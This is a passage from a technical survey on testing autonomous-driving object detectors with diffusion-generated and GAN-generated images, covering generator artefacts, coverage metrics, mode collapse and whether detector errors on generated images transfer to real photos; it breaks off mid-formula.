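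The loss in detection accuracy varies widely. *A PPO-Based Bitrate Allocation Conditional Diffusion Model for Remote Sensing Image Compression* (2026) ran YOLO detectors on aerial images and on copies compressed with a diffusion model, and the results differed by only about 0.02 on average. Buburuzan and colleagues used their inpainting model to put real objects back into their own scenes, and detection got only slightly worse. The detector FCOS3D, however, lost more than half of its mAP on NeuRAD's renderings of recorded views. A tester therefore has to run this control for each combination of generator and detector.

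Passing a photo through the generator with no edit can't rule out flaws that appear only during an edit, such as legs smeared into a wet road. Compression may also do more harm at dusk, when the pedestrian barely stands out from the background. The tester can check for that by passing real photos taken at dusk through the generator, again with no edit.

#### Repeat the edit with other seeds

If the detector misses the pedestrian with one random seed and finds it with nine others, the failure depends on some detail of that one image. The detail could be an artefact or something legitimate, such as an unusual pose.

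A detector failure that persists across seeds can still come from the generator. Azer and Flohr tried three seeds with depth guidance, and the generated bodies were wrong about equally often with each. Between 65.5% and 69.6% of nearby joints were correct.

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* used four sets of test images, all made by one inpainting model with slightly different settings. The number of missed objects per scene correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 between the sets, but only at 0.44 to 0.61 with misses on real objects. Part of that gap is noise, because each scene had 20 generated objects in every set but only one real object.

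#### Use a second generator

If a different generator produces the same scene and the detector fails again, a flaw peculiar to the first generator is less likely to be the cause. This test is weaker when the two generators share components. Many diffusion tools share an autoencoder, and two tools with the same decoder will lose the same small details. A GAN or a conventional graphics simulator is therefore a better check on a diffusion model.

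If the detector fails on images from both generators, the generators may still share a problem, such as training photos in which nobody wears a dark coat at dusk. If it fails only on the first generator's image, that generator isn't necessarily to blame, because the second may have drawn the pedestrian too clearly. The tester then needs to look for visible differences between the two images and test them one at a time.

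#### Undo the edit region by region

The tester can restore parts of the original photo and see when the detector recovers:

$$x_{test}=m\odot x_{edited}+(1-m)\odot x_{original}$$

The mask m is 1 where the edit stays and 0 where the tester restores the original pixels. If restoring a patch of sky brings the detection back, the edit to the sky contributed to the failure. If the detection comes back only when the tester restores the pedestrian, the cause lies in the pedestrian's pixels. The tester can then restore just the legs or just the coat.

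This test shows where in the image the cause lies, but not what it is. Restoring a light coat should also help a detector that really does struggle with dark ones, so an improvement doesn't prove that the generator is to blame. The mixed image is also artificial, with a daylit person on a dark street and a seam around the mask.

Seams left by image editing may affect detectors less than expected. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* includes a small control in which the researchers pasted patches of road over real objects. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, reported an object in only 1 of 16 images. In another 21 images, inpainting had removed the object altogether, and the detector reported nothing in its place.

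Another option is to protect regions during the edit. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) edits chest X-rays with one mask for what must change and another for what must stay. Without the second mask, removing a collapsed lung from the image could also remove the drainage tube used to treat it. The program restores the protected region at every step and lets the surroundings adjust, which avoids sharp borders. But it works on the compressed image, so even the protected region goes through the decoder.

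#### Compare with a matching real photo

The tester can search recorded drives for real photos of people in dark coats at dusk, at a similar distance and in similar rain. The reported weakness is probably real if the detector misses many of these people too, but looks doubtful if it finds them all.

A real photo rarely matches the generated image exactly, so a difference in pose, street lighting or camera may explain why the detector succeeds or fails on it. Real photos can support or weaken the claim that the detector has trouble with dark coats at dusk, but they can't show why it failed on the generated image. Datasets with a real and a simulated version of each scene, like the one Lambertenghi and Stocco used, remove much of this uncertainty, but only for scenes that someone has already filmed.

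#### Restage the scene

The strongest check is to recreate the generated scene with the same type of camera, for example by putting a person or a dummy in a dark coat 30 m away on a wet road at dusk. The car can stay parked, because the detector only processes images. If the detector misses the person or dummy, the weakness is real, even if the generated image was flawed.

Even if the detector finds the person in the restaged scene, it may still have a weakness, because the rain or light may have been slightly easier than in the generated scene. The tester should repeat the scene with small changes and record the detector's confidence each time. If confidence stays around 0.55, the generator exaggerated a real weakness. If it stays around 0.85, the reported failure was probably spurious.

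### When the generator makes the detector look better

A generator can also remove details that make real photos difficult for a detector. Night photos contain sensor noise, glare from headlights and clutter such as branches and litter. Compression discards some of this, and the decoder tends to replace it with smooth, typical surfaces. In *DA-VAE* (2026), an autoencoder stores fine detail in separate channels. With those channels set to zero, the images still looked plausible, but edges softened and fine textures, faces and text were lost.

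Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 6 brightness levels darker than the wall behind it, and sensor noise has a standard deviation of 6 levels per pixel. Averaging four neighbouring pixels halves the noise to 3 levels, so the coat stands out twice as clearly. But if the pedestrian is only a few pixels wide, averaging also mixes the coat with the wall and makes the person harder to see. Smoothing can therefore hide failures on nearby, poorly lit people and cause spurious failures on distant ones.

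Objects that a generator adds can also be too easy to find. In the tests on inpainted street objects, the classical detector Faster R-CNN missed 79% of the real objects but only 38% of the generated ones. Smoother pixels can't account for the whole gap, because the generated objects were of different kinds and the detector also drew about three times as many false boxes per inpainted image, some of which may have landed on an object by chance.

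The same study tested Grounding DINO on plain ovals pasted over the real objects. The detector found 175 of 179 white ovals, compared with 162 of the 179 real objects. Strong contrast with the road was apparently enough for detection. A detector may therefore find a crudely drawn object but miss a real one of the same size.

The no-edit control can reveal this problem if the tester applies it to real photos on which the detector fails. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a noisy night photo but finds the same pedestrian in the generated copy, the generator has removed part of the difficulty. The tester can also add noise and glare measured from the car's own camera to generated images on which the detector succeeded, then run the detector again. Both checks have to include passes as well as failures, because a tester who investigates only reported failures will miss weaknesses that the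 generator has hidden.

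## Which failures can a generator never show?

A generator that smooths out sensor noise still produces an image, and the tester can compare that image with a real night photo. If the generator never draws a person in a wheelchair, there is nothing to compare and no failure to report. A search that finds no failures has therefore tested the detector only on images from the set

$$R=\{\,G(x,\theta)\;:\;x\in X,\ \theta\in\Theta,\ V(G(x,\theta))=1\,\}$$

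Here X is the set of source scenes, Θ is the search space, and V is the validator, which returns 1 for an image it accepts. In practice the search tries only a small part of R.

### Why an image can be missing

The training data may lack the event altogether. According to *RCG* (2025), large driving datasets overwhelmingly show ordinary behaviour, and truly critical interactions are sparse or missing. A text-guided model can partly make up for this by combining things it learned separately, such as the elephant and the road in Waymo's clips, but it can't combine parts it never learned.

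Sometimes the training data does contain the examples, but the generator doesn't learn to produce them. Researchers call this mode dropping, where a mode is a distinct kind of image.

The tester may also be unable to change some conditions. BEV2EGO has no setting for the time of day, and a reconstructed drive keeps the weather in which it was recorded.

Generators can also miss failures caused by optical effects that many of them don't model. Light from a low sun scatters inside the lens and spreads a bright haze over the picture (lens flare). Headlights can exceed the brightest value the sensor can record (saturation), which wipes out detail around them. A wet road reflects those headlights, and the reflections have to move correctly as the car moves. Diffusion models can imitate such effects from their training photos, but nothing forces the flare to match the sun's position or the tested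 camera's lens. Lindström and colleagues avoided heavy rain in their NeuRAD tests because of flare and spray.

Many cameras also read the image row by row (a rolling shutter), so fast-moving objects appear to lean. Suppose a camera takes 30 ms to read 900 rows and has a focal length of 1,250 pixels. A car 1.5 m tall that crosses 5 m ahead at 50 km/h appears to lean by about 43 pixels. Some renderers, including NeuRAD, model this effect. A renderer that draws the whole frame at a single instant shows the car upright, so a search with it can't reveal that a detector fails on leaning cars.

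Finally, the validator may reject the image. DeepRoad's validator rejected all real rain images, so a search using it could hardly report a failure in rain. Truncating a GAN's latent vectors has a similar effect. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) found in tests on generated faces that with full truncation, image quality remained high but the generator could match none of the real photos.

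### Precision and recall of a generator

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced separate scores for the quality of generated images and their coverage of real ones. The scores are called precision and recall, as they are for detectors, but are defined differently. Precision is the probability that a random generated image falls within the range of real images, and recall is the probability that a random real image falls within the range of images the generator can produce.

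To estimate recall, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues convert equal numbers of real and generated images into neural-network features. They draw a sphere around each generated image that just reaches its k-th nearest generated neighbour, usually with k = 3. A real photo counts as covered if it lies in at least one sphere:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{|\Phi_r|}\sum_{\phi_r\in\Phi_r} f(\phi_r,\Phi_g)$$

Φ_r and Φ_g are the sets of real and generated features, and f is 1 for a covered photo and 0 otherwise. Precision is computed the same way with the two sets swapped.

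In the following made-up example, images of the same kind lie close together and different kinds lie far apart.

| Kind of image | Real photos | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in ordinary clothes, daylight | 900 | 970 |
| Pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk | 60 | 20 |
| Person in a wheelchair | 30 | 0 |
| Pedestrian in a reflective coat at night | 10 | 0 |
| Smeared figure that no camera would record | 0 | 10 |

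Precision is 990/1,000, or 99%, and recall is 960/1,000, or 96%. Both are high even though the generator has produced no wheelchairs and no reflective coats at night, and its recall on the 40 photos of those subjects is zero.

The 20 generated dark coats also cover all 60 real ones. *CADMA* (2026) criticises older scores for allowing this, and instead pairs each generated image with at most one real photo. In the example, it would pair 900 + 20 = 920 photos, for a score of 92%. The four-point drop from 96% measures how thinly the generator covers the dark coats. The 70 surplus daylight pedestrians give a collapse score of 7%.

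The 92% is the better guide to a random sample of generated images. For a search, 96% may be fairer, because the search can steer towards dark coats even if the generator rarely produces them by chance. The older score falls only when a kind of image disappears completely. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) gradually removed the digits 1 to 9 from a set of generated digits, and standard recall did not change until they were all gone.

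A good FID can also hide omissions. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN had a good FID on lemons and broccoli despite very low recall, because real photos of these things vary little.

None of these scores can certify a generator. In *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested such scores with simple checks that had known answers, and every score failed many of them. Rare kinds are especially hard to score. CADMA normally draws its spheres around real photos with k = 70, so if only ten photos show reflective coats, the spheres around them must extend to photos of something else. CADMA limits the size of large spheres, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

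### What GANs leave out

GAN training penalizes fake-looking images much more than omissions, because the discriminator scores only the images it receives, and a generator that draws no wheelchairs produces no bad wheelchair images to score. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) adds that the designer can't control which training examples the model ignores, or how many.

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for objects missing from GAN images. They ran a segmentation network on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones and compared how many pixels each of 336 object classes covered. A GAN trained on photos of churches generated too few people, cars and fences. StyleGAN, the best of the GANs trained on bedrooms, matched the real statistics much more closely but still generated too few people.

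*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* also tested whether a GAN could reproduce individual real photos. Searching for a latent vector that reproduces a photo often fails even if one exists, so the method searched for the best input to the generator's later layers instead. The whole generator can't draw anything that its later layers can't, so this easier search still reveals real gaps. In the reconstructions of real photos, large human figures were missing without a visible trace, so a tester who inspected the images for flaws would have found nothing wrong. A failed search is an unlikely explanation for the missing figures, because the method reproduced the GAN's own images almost perfectly.

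StyleGAN-XL, a newer GAN, still has gaps. Among 25,000 of its small images, *CADMA* found none close to certain real photos of old-style aircraft and roosters, and it found too many red cars.

### Collapse in diffusion models

Diffusion models generally cover more than GANs. On ImageNet, *CADMA* found that the average share of paired photos was 71% for the diffusion models it tested and 53% for the GANs. Coverage also depends on the settings. The first two rows below compare one diffusion model, DiT, at two guidance scales. The last two compare a standard diffusion model with a consistency model, a type designed to generate images in very few steps. The "nothing nearby" column is derived from the paper's other scores.

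| Generator | Real photos | Precision | Paired | Nothing generated nearby | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, guidance 1.5 | ImageNet | 73.1% | 78.6% | 12.7% | 4.2% |
| DiT, guidance 4 | ImageNet | 92.6% | 82.6% | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| ADM | Bedrooms | 52.1% | 68.7% | 22.8% | 1.5% |
| Consistency model | Bedrooms | 37.7% | 28.8% | 43.0% | 26.8% |

Stronger guidance improved precision and paired more photos, but it slightly raised the share of real photos with no generated image nearby, which is the share that matters most to a search. That share was nearly twice as large for the consistency model as for ADM. The two models differ in more than speed, but the result is a reason for caution in closed-loop tests, which depend on fast generators.

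Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, explain the pull of guidance with a simplified mathematical model. Guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each kind of image, and also multiplies the probability of every image by a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{w-1}{2w}\,\lVert z\rVert^2\right)$$

where w is the guidance scale and z is the starting noise that leads to the image. The weight is highest for the image that grows from zero noise, so samples crowd around that one typical picture. The fraction in the exponent never exceeds ½, however large w becomes, and Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the collapse has a limit.

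They tested this on an image model, using prompts whose results were split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance increased, the version in the zero-noise image became more common, but the other still appeared. This suggests that, in a road test, the prompt "a pedestrian crossing" may produce mostly one pose and direction at high guidance, with the others still possible but harder to find.

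Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, tried to restore variety without changing the model. They generated four images from one prompt, measured how different the images were, and adjusted the starting noise to increase the difference. The result depended heavily on which measure they optimised. Ordinary samples from SDXL-Turbo scored 2.0 out of 4 for the effective number of different images in the set. Optimising LPIPS raised this score only to 2.3, while optimising a measure of variety across the whole set raised it to 4.0.

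When Harrington and colleagues optimised noise with LPIPS, a surfboard that was missing at the start was still missing at the end. They explain that LPIPS varies the features already in the picture instead of introducing new objects, and suggest that more weight on following the prompt could help. This is a single illustrated case, but studies of test generators, such as the one of Mimicry and truncation, also use LPIPS to report diversity. A high value there may reflect new textures and colours rather than new objects. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) similarly reports that another noise-optimisation method mostly changed the style, though the paper promotes a competing method.

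### Survivorship bias in world models

Drivers of recording cars brake or swerve when a situation becomes dangerous, so almost all the dangerous situations in their recordings end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that a world model trained on such recordings learns the safe endings along with the dangerous situations.

The researchers tested this on 100 dashcam videos of real crashes from the MM-AU dataset. They gave each model the path the car actually took and one frame from shortly before the impact, and the model generated what followed. People who didn't know which model had made each video judged whether it showed a collision.

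The team also trained its own neutral world model (NWM) on 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, of which 6,194 showed crashes. Other road users often fill only a small part of the frame, so the team gave extra weight to errors inside the boxes around them during training.

| Videos that showed a collision | Vista | GEM | NWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting 0.5 s before a real crash (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
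| Starting from uneventful MM-AU driving (50 clips) | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Even starting half a second before impact, when a crash was almost certain, Vista and GEM, another open driving model, generated videos without the crash in about nine scenes out of ten. Most often, the ego car left the requested path, for example by stopping. In other videos, the vehicle ahead kept pace so the gap never closed, or a van on a collision course vanished.

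NWM had an advantage because it trained on other videos from the same dataset. But it turned only 4 of the 50 uneventful clips into crashes, so it had not simply learned to turn dashcam footage into crashes. A trial with a different camera also supports the result. The researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy across the path of a research van and used each world model to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, NWM led to the right choice in all 30 frames, and Vista in 30% of them. Before that, Vista always led to the right choice, while NWM led to braking too early in 3 of 30 frames.

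But a lack of crash data may not be the whole explanation. Vista also strays from the requested path in uneventful driving, and the three models differ in more than their training data.

The images missing from a detector test are those from the last moments before impact, when a vehicle fills the view at an odd angle or the bonnet hides part of a person. A search in Vista would seldom reach them. NWM can generate them, and a tester can also use boxes to prescribe another road user's movement. Vehicles directed this way moved sideways almost as far as requested (a slope of 0.96), and pedestrians somewhat less (0.84). But NWM produces only a front view of 512 by 320 pixels, so a pedestrian who is 40 pixels wide in an image 1,600 pixels wide would shrink to about 13.

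### Looking for the gaps

A direct way to look for gaps is to try to reproduce failures that have already happened:

1. The tester collects real photos that the detector got wrong, along with images from incidents. They should be newer than the generator's training data, so that it can't have memorised them.
2. The tester tries to recreate each scene using only the settings that the search can change.
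3. The tester runs the detector on the closest result.

If a tester can't recreate the scene in a photo that the detector failed on, the generator or its controls are missing something the scene needs. If the recreated scene looks right but the detector now succeeds, the generator may have left out whatever made the photo difficult. Having the generator copy the photo directly is too easy a test, because the search may have no settings that produce the same image. *RCG* mentions datasets of real accidents and near misses, but some come from fixed surveillance cameras and show the scene from the wrong position.

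The tester can also go through the operational design domain condition by condition. This made-up extract shows why each entry needs two answers.

| Condition | Can the tester request it? | Does the image show it correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Rain by day | Yes | Yes |
| Rain at night with oncoming traffic | Yes | No, the road doesn't reflect the headlights |
| Low sun straight ahead | No | – |
| Person in a wheelchair | Yes, in the prompt | No, the generator draws a standing person |

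Every "no" is a condition that needs another kind of test, such as a staged scene.

A third method is to hold out real photos of rare situations from the generator's training and calculate recall for them alone. In the earlier example, recall was 96% overall but would be zero for reflective coats at night. The tester should repeat the calculation with a second set of real photos in place of the generated ones, to see what score good coverage would get. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that the field still lacks standard protocols for measuring coverage of rare events, and warns that steering a generator towards danger may produce only a few kinds of dangerous scene.

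All three methods start from something a person already knows, whether a past failure, a condition on a list or a photo in an archive. They can prove that a gap exists, but they can't put an upper limit on the number of gaps nobody has thought of. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous scene, each occurring once in a million kilometres on average, so that together they occur once every 1,000 km. A company with 100,000 km of recordings would have examples of about 95 kinds. Even if its generator reproduced all 95 perfectly, the company would not know whether the generator could produce any of the other 905.

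## Do errors on generated images predict errors on real ones?

A generator that leaves out many kinds of scene can still be useful for testing a detector on the scenes it does produce, as long as the detector makes much the same errors on generated images as on real ones. This match is called transfer. Transfer can mean four things, listed from easiest to hardest to achieve.

| Claim | Example | What a tester could then decide |
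|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | Detector A misses fewer pedestrians than detector B on both kinds of image | Which detector to use |
| Same average | Detector A misses 10% of pedestrians on both | Whether it meets a target |
| Same trend | Its miss rate rises from 5% in light fog to 20% in dense fog on both | In how much fog the car should slow down |
| Same errors | It misses the same pedestrians on both | Whether a particular failure needs fixing |

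If a detector makes the same errors on the same objects in generated and real images, the other three claims also hold, but any of those three can hold when the errors differ. Most published evidence is about ranking. A search for failures needs the last claim, that the errors match, because its result is a particular image.

### Equal miss rates, different misses

Suppose a tester has 1,000 pedestrians, each in a real photo and in a generated version of the same scene. These made-up counts show how the detector might do:

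| | Missed in the real photo | Found in the real photo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in the generated image | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Found in the generated image | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 40% of the misses on generated images also occur on real images, and 60 of the 100 misses on real images do not occur on the generated ones. Comparing averages would not show this disagreement, because the miss rate is 10% on both kinds of image.

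The overlap is still well above the roughly 10 pedestrians that the two sets of misses would share if they were unrelated. A miss on the generated image raises the chance of a real miss from 10% to 40%, which justifies checking that scene but is not enough to report a defect.

### Do generated images rank models correctly?

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, ran the largest test of using diffusion images to rank models. They collected 40 segmentation models that had seen only Cityscapes photos in training. They trained a ControlNet to turn Cityscapes segmentation masks into street images, and added "in fog" or "in night" to the text prompt. The generator's extra training included no photos of the new conditions, and the masks served as labels for the generated images.

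Each model has one mIoU score on the generated images and one on real photos of the same condition. The real photos came from ACDC, a dataset of streets in bad weather and at night, and from a dataset of Indian roads. The table gives the correlation between the two scores across models, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Source of test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
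|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GAN trained on real photos of the condition | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Physics-based fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.85 means that scores on generated images put a random pair of models in the right order about 82% of the time. That is good enough for discarding weak prototypes, one of the uses Loiseau and colleagues suggest. It is less helpful for choosing between two versions of the same detector, because the 40 models ranged from small, old networks to large transformers, and similar models are harder to rank.

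The diffusion models did about as well as the GAN, which needed real photos of each condition. The fairest baseline is the score on ordinary Cityscapes photos, which requires no extra work. At night, the correlation for generated images was more than twice as high as for ordinary photos. In fog, the correlation for ordinary photos was already 0.78, and images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not improve on it, but images from the larger model did.

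Scores for single classes transferred less well. For people, the correlation was 0.72 at night, 0.56 in fog and 0.52 in rain. It was 0.27 for riders in fog and 0.32 for buses at night. A correlation for mIoU is therefore not a reliable guide for a tester who cares about pedestrians, because mIoU partly depends on large surfaces such as road and buildings.

Loiseau and colleagues also used the generated images to rescale each model's raw scores so that its confidence better matched its accuracy. For rain, this improved calibration on real photos for all 40 models, but so did using a mixture of generated conditions that contained no rain. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from using unfamiliar images in general, rather than images of rain.

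#### Simple filters

A generator is also only worth using if it improves on methods that take much less compute. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) applied a standard set of 15 filters, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to Cityscapes photos and compared segmentation models' scores on the filtered photos with their scores on ACDC.

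| Filter | Real photos | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The snow filter predicted performance in real snow about as well as the diffusion models' snow did, though its images look clearly different from real snow. Generated images can therefore predict errors on real ones without looking realistic. The frost filter, which lays a half-transparent picture of frost over the photo, predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did. The brightness filter unsurprisingly predicted performance at night poorly, since it makes photos lighter.

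Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that real photographs of such conditions are unnecessary. Their own results for fog and night don't support such a broad conclusion. The correlation also depends on which models a study includes. Loiseau and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.70 on their 40 models for fog from the same family of filters, twice the value Agnihotri and colleagues found.

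#### Classifiers trained on generated images

Odunlami and colleagues, whose deliberately constructed classifier failed on almost every real photo, also tested ordinary networks. They trained 90 architectures on generated pictures of big cats and bears, then measured each network's error on generated and on real test images. For each generator, the two errors had a strong linear relationship, and r² reached 0.92 for Qwen-Image.

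This happened even though another network could tell the real and generated images apart almost perfectly. Testers can therefore use generated images to rank models well even when the images contain visible or invisible traces of their generator. But the result holds within one generator at a time, so a tester can't compare one network's error on FLUX images with another's on Qwen images. The networks had also trained on generated images, while a car's detector has usually trained on real ones.

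#### What a correlation leaves out

Correlation doesn't measure whether error rates on generated images match those on real ones. Suppose three detectors miss 5%, 10% and 15% of real pedestrians, and 25%, 30% and 35% of generated ones. The correlation is 1, but the generated images overstate every detector's miss rate by 20 percentage points. At most a third of the middle detector's misses on generated pedestrians can correspond to misses on real ones, because it misses only 10% of real pedestrians.

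FCOS3D lost more than half of its mAP on rendered views of recorded drives, so gaps of this size do occur. The 0.91 correlation for occlusion in the BEV2EGO tests doesn't rule out such a gap.

### Can an image score stand in for a real comparison?

Real photos of rare conditions are scarce, so testers would like to predict whether errors will carry over to real photos using the generated images alone, or at least a standard image score. Lambertenghi and Stocco compared 13 such scores with the errors of YOLOv3 on translated images of vehicles and those of DAVE-2, a steering model, on a track for model cars.

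Ten of the scores compare one generated image with its real counterpart. Their correlations with the models' errors all lay between −0.45 and 0.45, and some had the wrong sign. For example, a higher PSNR should go with smaller errors, and it did for CycleGAN images on the steering task, but pix2pix images with a higher PSNR led to larger errors on the vehicle task (correlations of 0.30 to 0.35). A score based on neural-network features, similar to LPIPS, had almost no relationship with YOLOv3's errors on CycleGAN images.

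The other three scores, including FID, compare whole sets of images. FID's correlation with errors was 0.24 on the vehicle task and 0.64 on the steering task. Each of the study's six trained generators has only one FID value per task, so these correlations could easily change with a few more generators.

OC-TSS, the segmentation check that Baresi and colleagues later used on roads, was the only score with a stable relationship to errors on both tasks. It uses only the class that matters to each task, vehicles for YOLOv3 and road for DAVE-2. A version that included all the relevant classes did no better than the existing scores.

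OC-TSS had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.44 with steering errors. Even its best result for vehicles, a correlation of 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in the errors. A tester can reasonably use OC-TSS to reject the worst images or compare two generators, but not to determine whether a particular miss would also occur on a real image.

### Comparing similar objects

Exact pairs of real and generated images are hard to obtain. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, get around this by comparing objects in similar surroundings. They worked with traffic cones, a small robot car and a conventional simulator:

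1. The program takes one labelled cone and cuts out the patch of the label map around it.
2. It finds all cones, real and simulated, whose patches overlap with this one by more than a chosen threshold.
3. It collects the detector's IoU for each of these cones.
4. It measures how far apart the real and simulated IoU values are, using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of values would have to move to match the other.
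5. It repeats this for every cone and averages the distances.

The same procedure can compare two sets of real photos, which gives a baseline because a detector's scores also vary between real recordings. The program also lists cones with no counterpart in the other set, which reveals situations the simulator never produced.

A tester could get evidence about trends by applying the method to generated pedestrians and checking whether the detector's scores fall by the same amount on generated and real images as pedestrians become smaller or more crowded. But the label map contains only positions and classes, so the program would treat a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk as equivalent to one in a white coat at noon. The tester would have to add lighting and clothing to the definition of "similar".

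#### Same answer, different evidence

A model may give the same answer for a real photo and its generated counterpart while relying on different parts of each. For example, a steering model might follow the lane edges in the photo but react to an odd texture in the generated sky, and happen to choose the same angle for both. It could then choose different angles for the next pair.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, test for this. For each image, a program searches for a small change that shifts the model's output by a set amount. The size of that change at each pixel gives a map M of the regions that matter to the model. After averaging the maps over a coarse grid of h by w cells, the program compares the real image x_r with the generated image x_s:

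$$D=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{p=1}^{hw}\left(\tilde M(x_r)_p-\tilde M(x_s)_p\right)^2$$

A low value means the model relied on similar regions in both images. A second version adds up the map by class, so a tester can see, for example, whether the model relied more on the sky and less on the road.

The researchers applied this to ten ControlNet generators and three perception models, with pairs based on the KITTI dataset of real drives and its virtual copy. Agreement between the outputs and similarity in appearance were each at most weakly related to D. The maps are noisy and depend on the settings of the program that makes them, which could weaken the relationship. But in a control with a planted difference, the method detected it while the outputs still agreed.

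### Why a search makes transfer worse

All the correlations above come from images that nobody had selected for causing errors. But a search returns the most extreme results it finds, and these tend to be partly due to chance.

Let m be the average safety margin, equal on real and generated images, and r the correlation between the two margins across scenes. If the margins follow a joint normal distribution with equal spread, a scene with the generated margin g has an expected real margin of

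$$m+r\,(g-m)$$

Suppose m is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the detector fails on about 2.3% of real images. A search tries 1,000 generated images and returns the worst, which will have a margin of about −0.19.

| Correlation r across scenes | Expected real margin | Chance that the detector also fails on the real image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.14 | 98% |
| 0.7 | −0.04 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 33% |
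| 0.3 | 0.15 | 14% |

Even at 0.3, the reported scene is about six times as likely as a random one to cause a real failure, so the search helps the tester decide where to look. But at 0.5 or below, the reported failure is more likely to be spurious than real.

The correlations from the studies of segmentation models, such as 0.85, can't be used as r here, because they describe how scores vary from one model to another, while r describes how one model's margin varies from scene to scene. The three detectors had a perfect correlation even though at least two thirds of their misses were spurious, which shows how different these can be. The table is also optimistic for an adaptive search, which can move into a region that the generator draws badly, where r may be close to zero.

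#### Studies that took search results into the real world

Few studies have tested this directly, and the clearest used whole vehicles and conventional simulators. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues selected test cases in simulation and ran them on a track with a real self-driving car. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that 62.5% of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in reality, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe in reality. These percentages would fit 5 of 8 and 14 of 15 runs. If the samples were that small, the true share of simulated failures that also occur in reality could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

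*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested a physical robot with disturbances found by a search. Simulation predicted 67% of the real failures. Another 28 disturbances looked harmless in simulation but drove the robot out of bounds. The paper suggests sensor noise, friction and lighting as possible reasons, so some of these misses may not be related to images.

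*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) is closer to perception testing. Its tool, MIRAGE, uses a diffusion model to find road images that make a mapping network miss a road boundary or add a false one. The researchers also found the same kinds of failure in real driving footage. This makes the weakness credible, but it doesn't show how many of MIRAGE's images would still cause errors if they were real photos. Any long recording is likely to contain some missed boundaries, regardless of what a search has found.

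The researchers whose search found orange minivans misclassified as snowplows also counted errors on matching real photos, but they had only 16 photos. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) has a stronger design, in which the researchers rebuild failing scenes in the real world and rerun the model on them.

A tester can estimate what share of the failures found by a search also occur in real scenes by restaging a random sample of them. If 12 of 20 restaged scenes cause a failure, the best estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. The sample has to be random because the most convincing images are probably the most likely to transfer, so choosing them would probably inflate the estimate. The result applies only to that search, generator and detector, so changing any of them requires a new sample.

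### Correcting an average with a few real pairs

The prospects are better for estimating a miss rate. A tester with many generated images and a small set of real and generated pairs can combine them so that the generator's bias cancels out. In Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, the researchers do this with control variates, a standard statistical method:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i+\beta\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\right)$$

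Fᵢ is the real result for pair i, such as 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a detected one. Gᵢ is the result on the generated image of the same pair, and G′ⱼ is the result on one of k further generated images. The bracket shows whether the n paired scenes were harder or easier than usual, and β sets how strongly to correct for this.

In the paired table, the real and generated miss rates are both 10%. Suppose the detector also misses 11% of pedestrians in 100,000 further generated images. The paired scenes were apparently a little easier than average, so the estimate of the real miss rate should go up. The best β here is 0.33, which gives 10% + 0.33 × (11% − 10%), or about 10.3%. If the generator smeared every pedestrian and raised both generated miss rates by 20 points, the difference between them would stay the same, and so would the correction.

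With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

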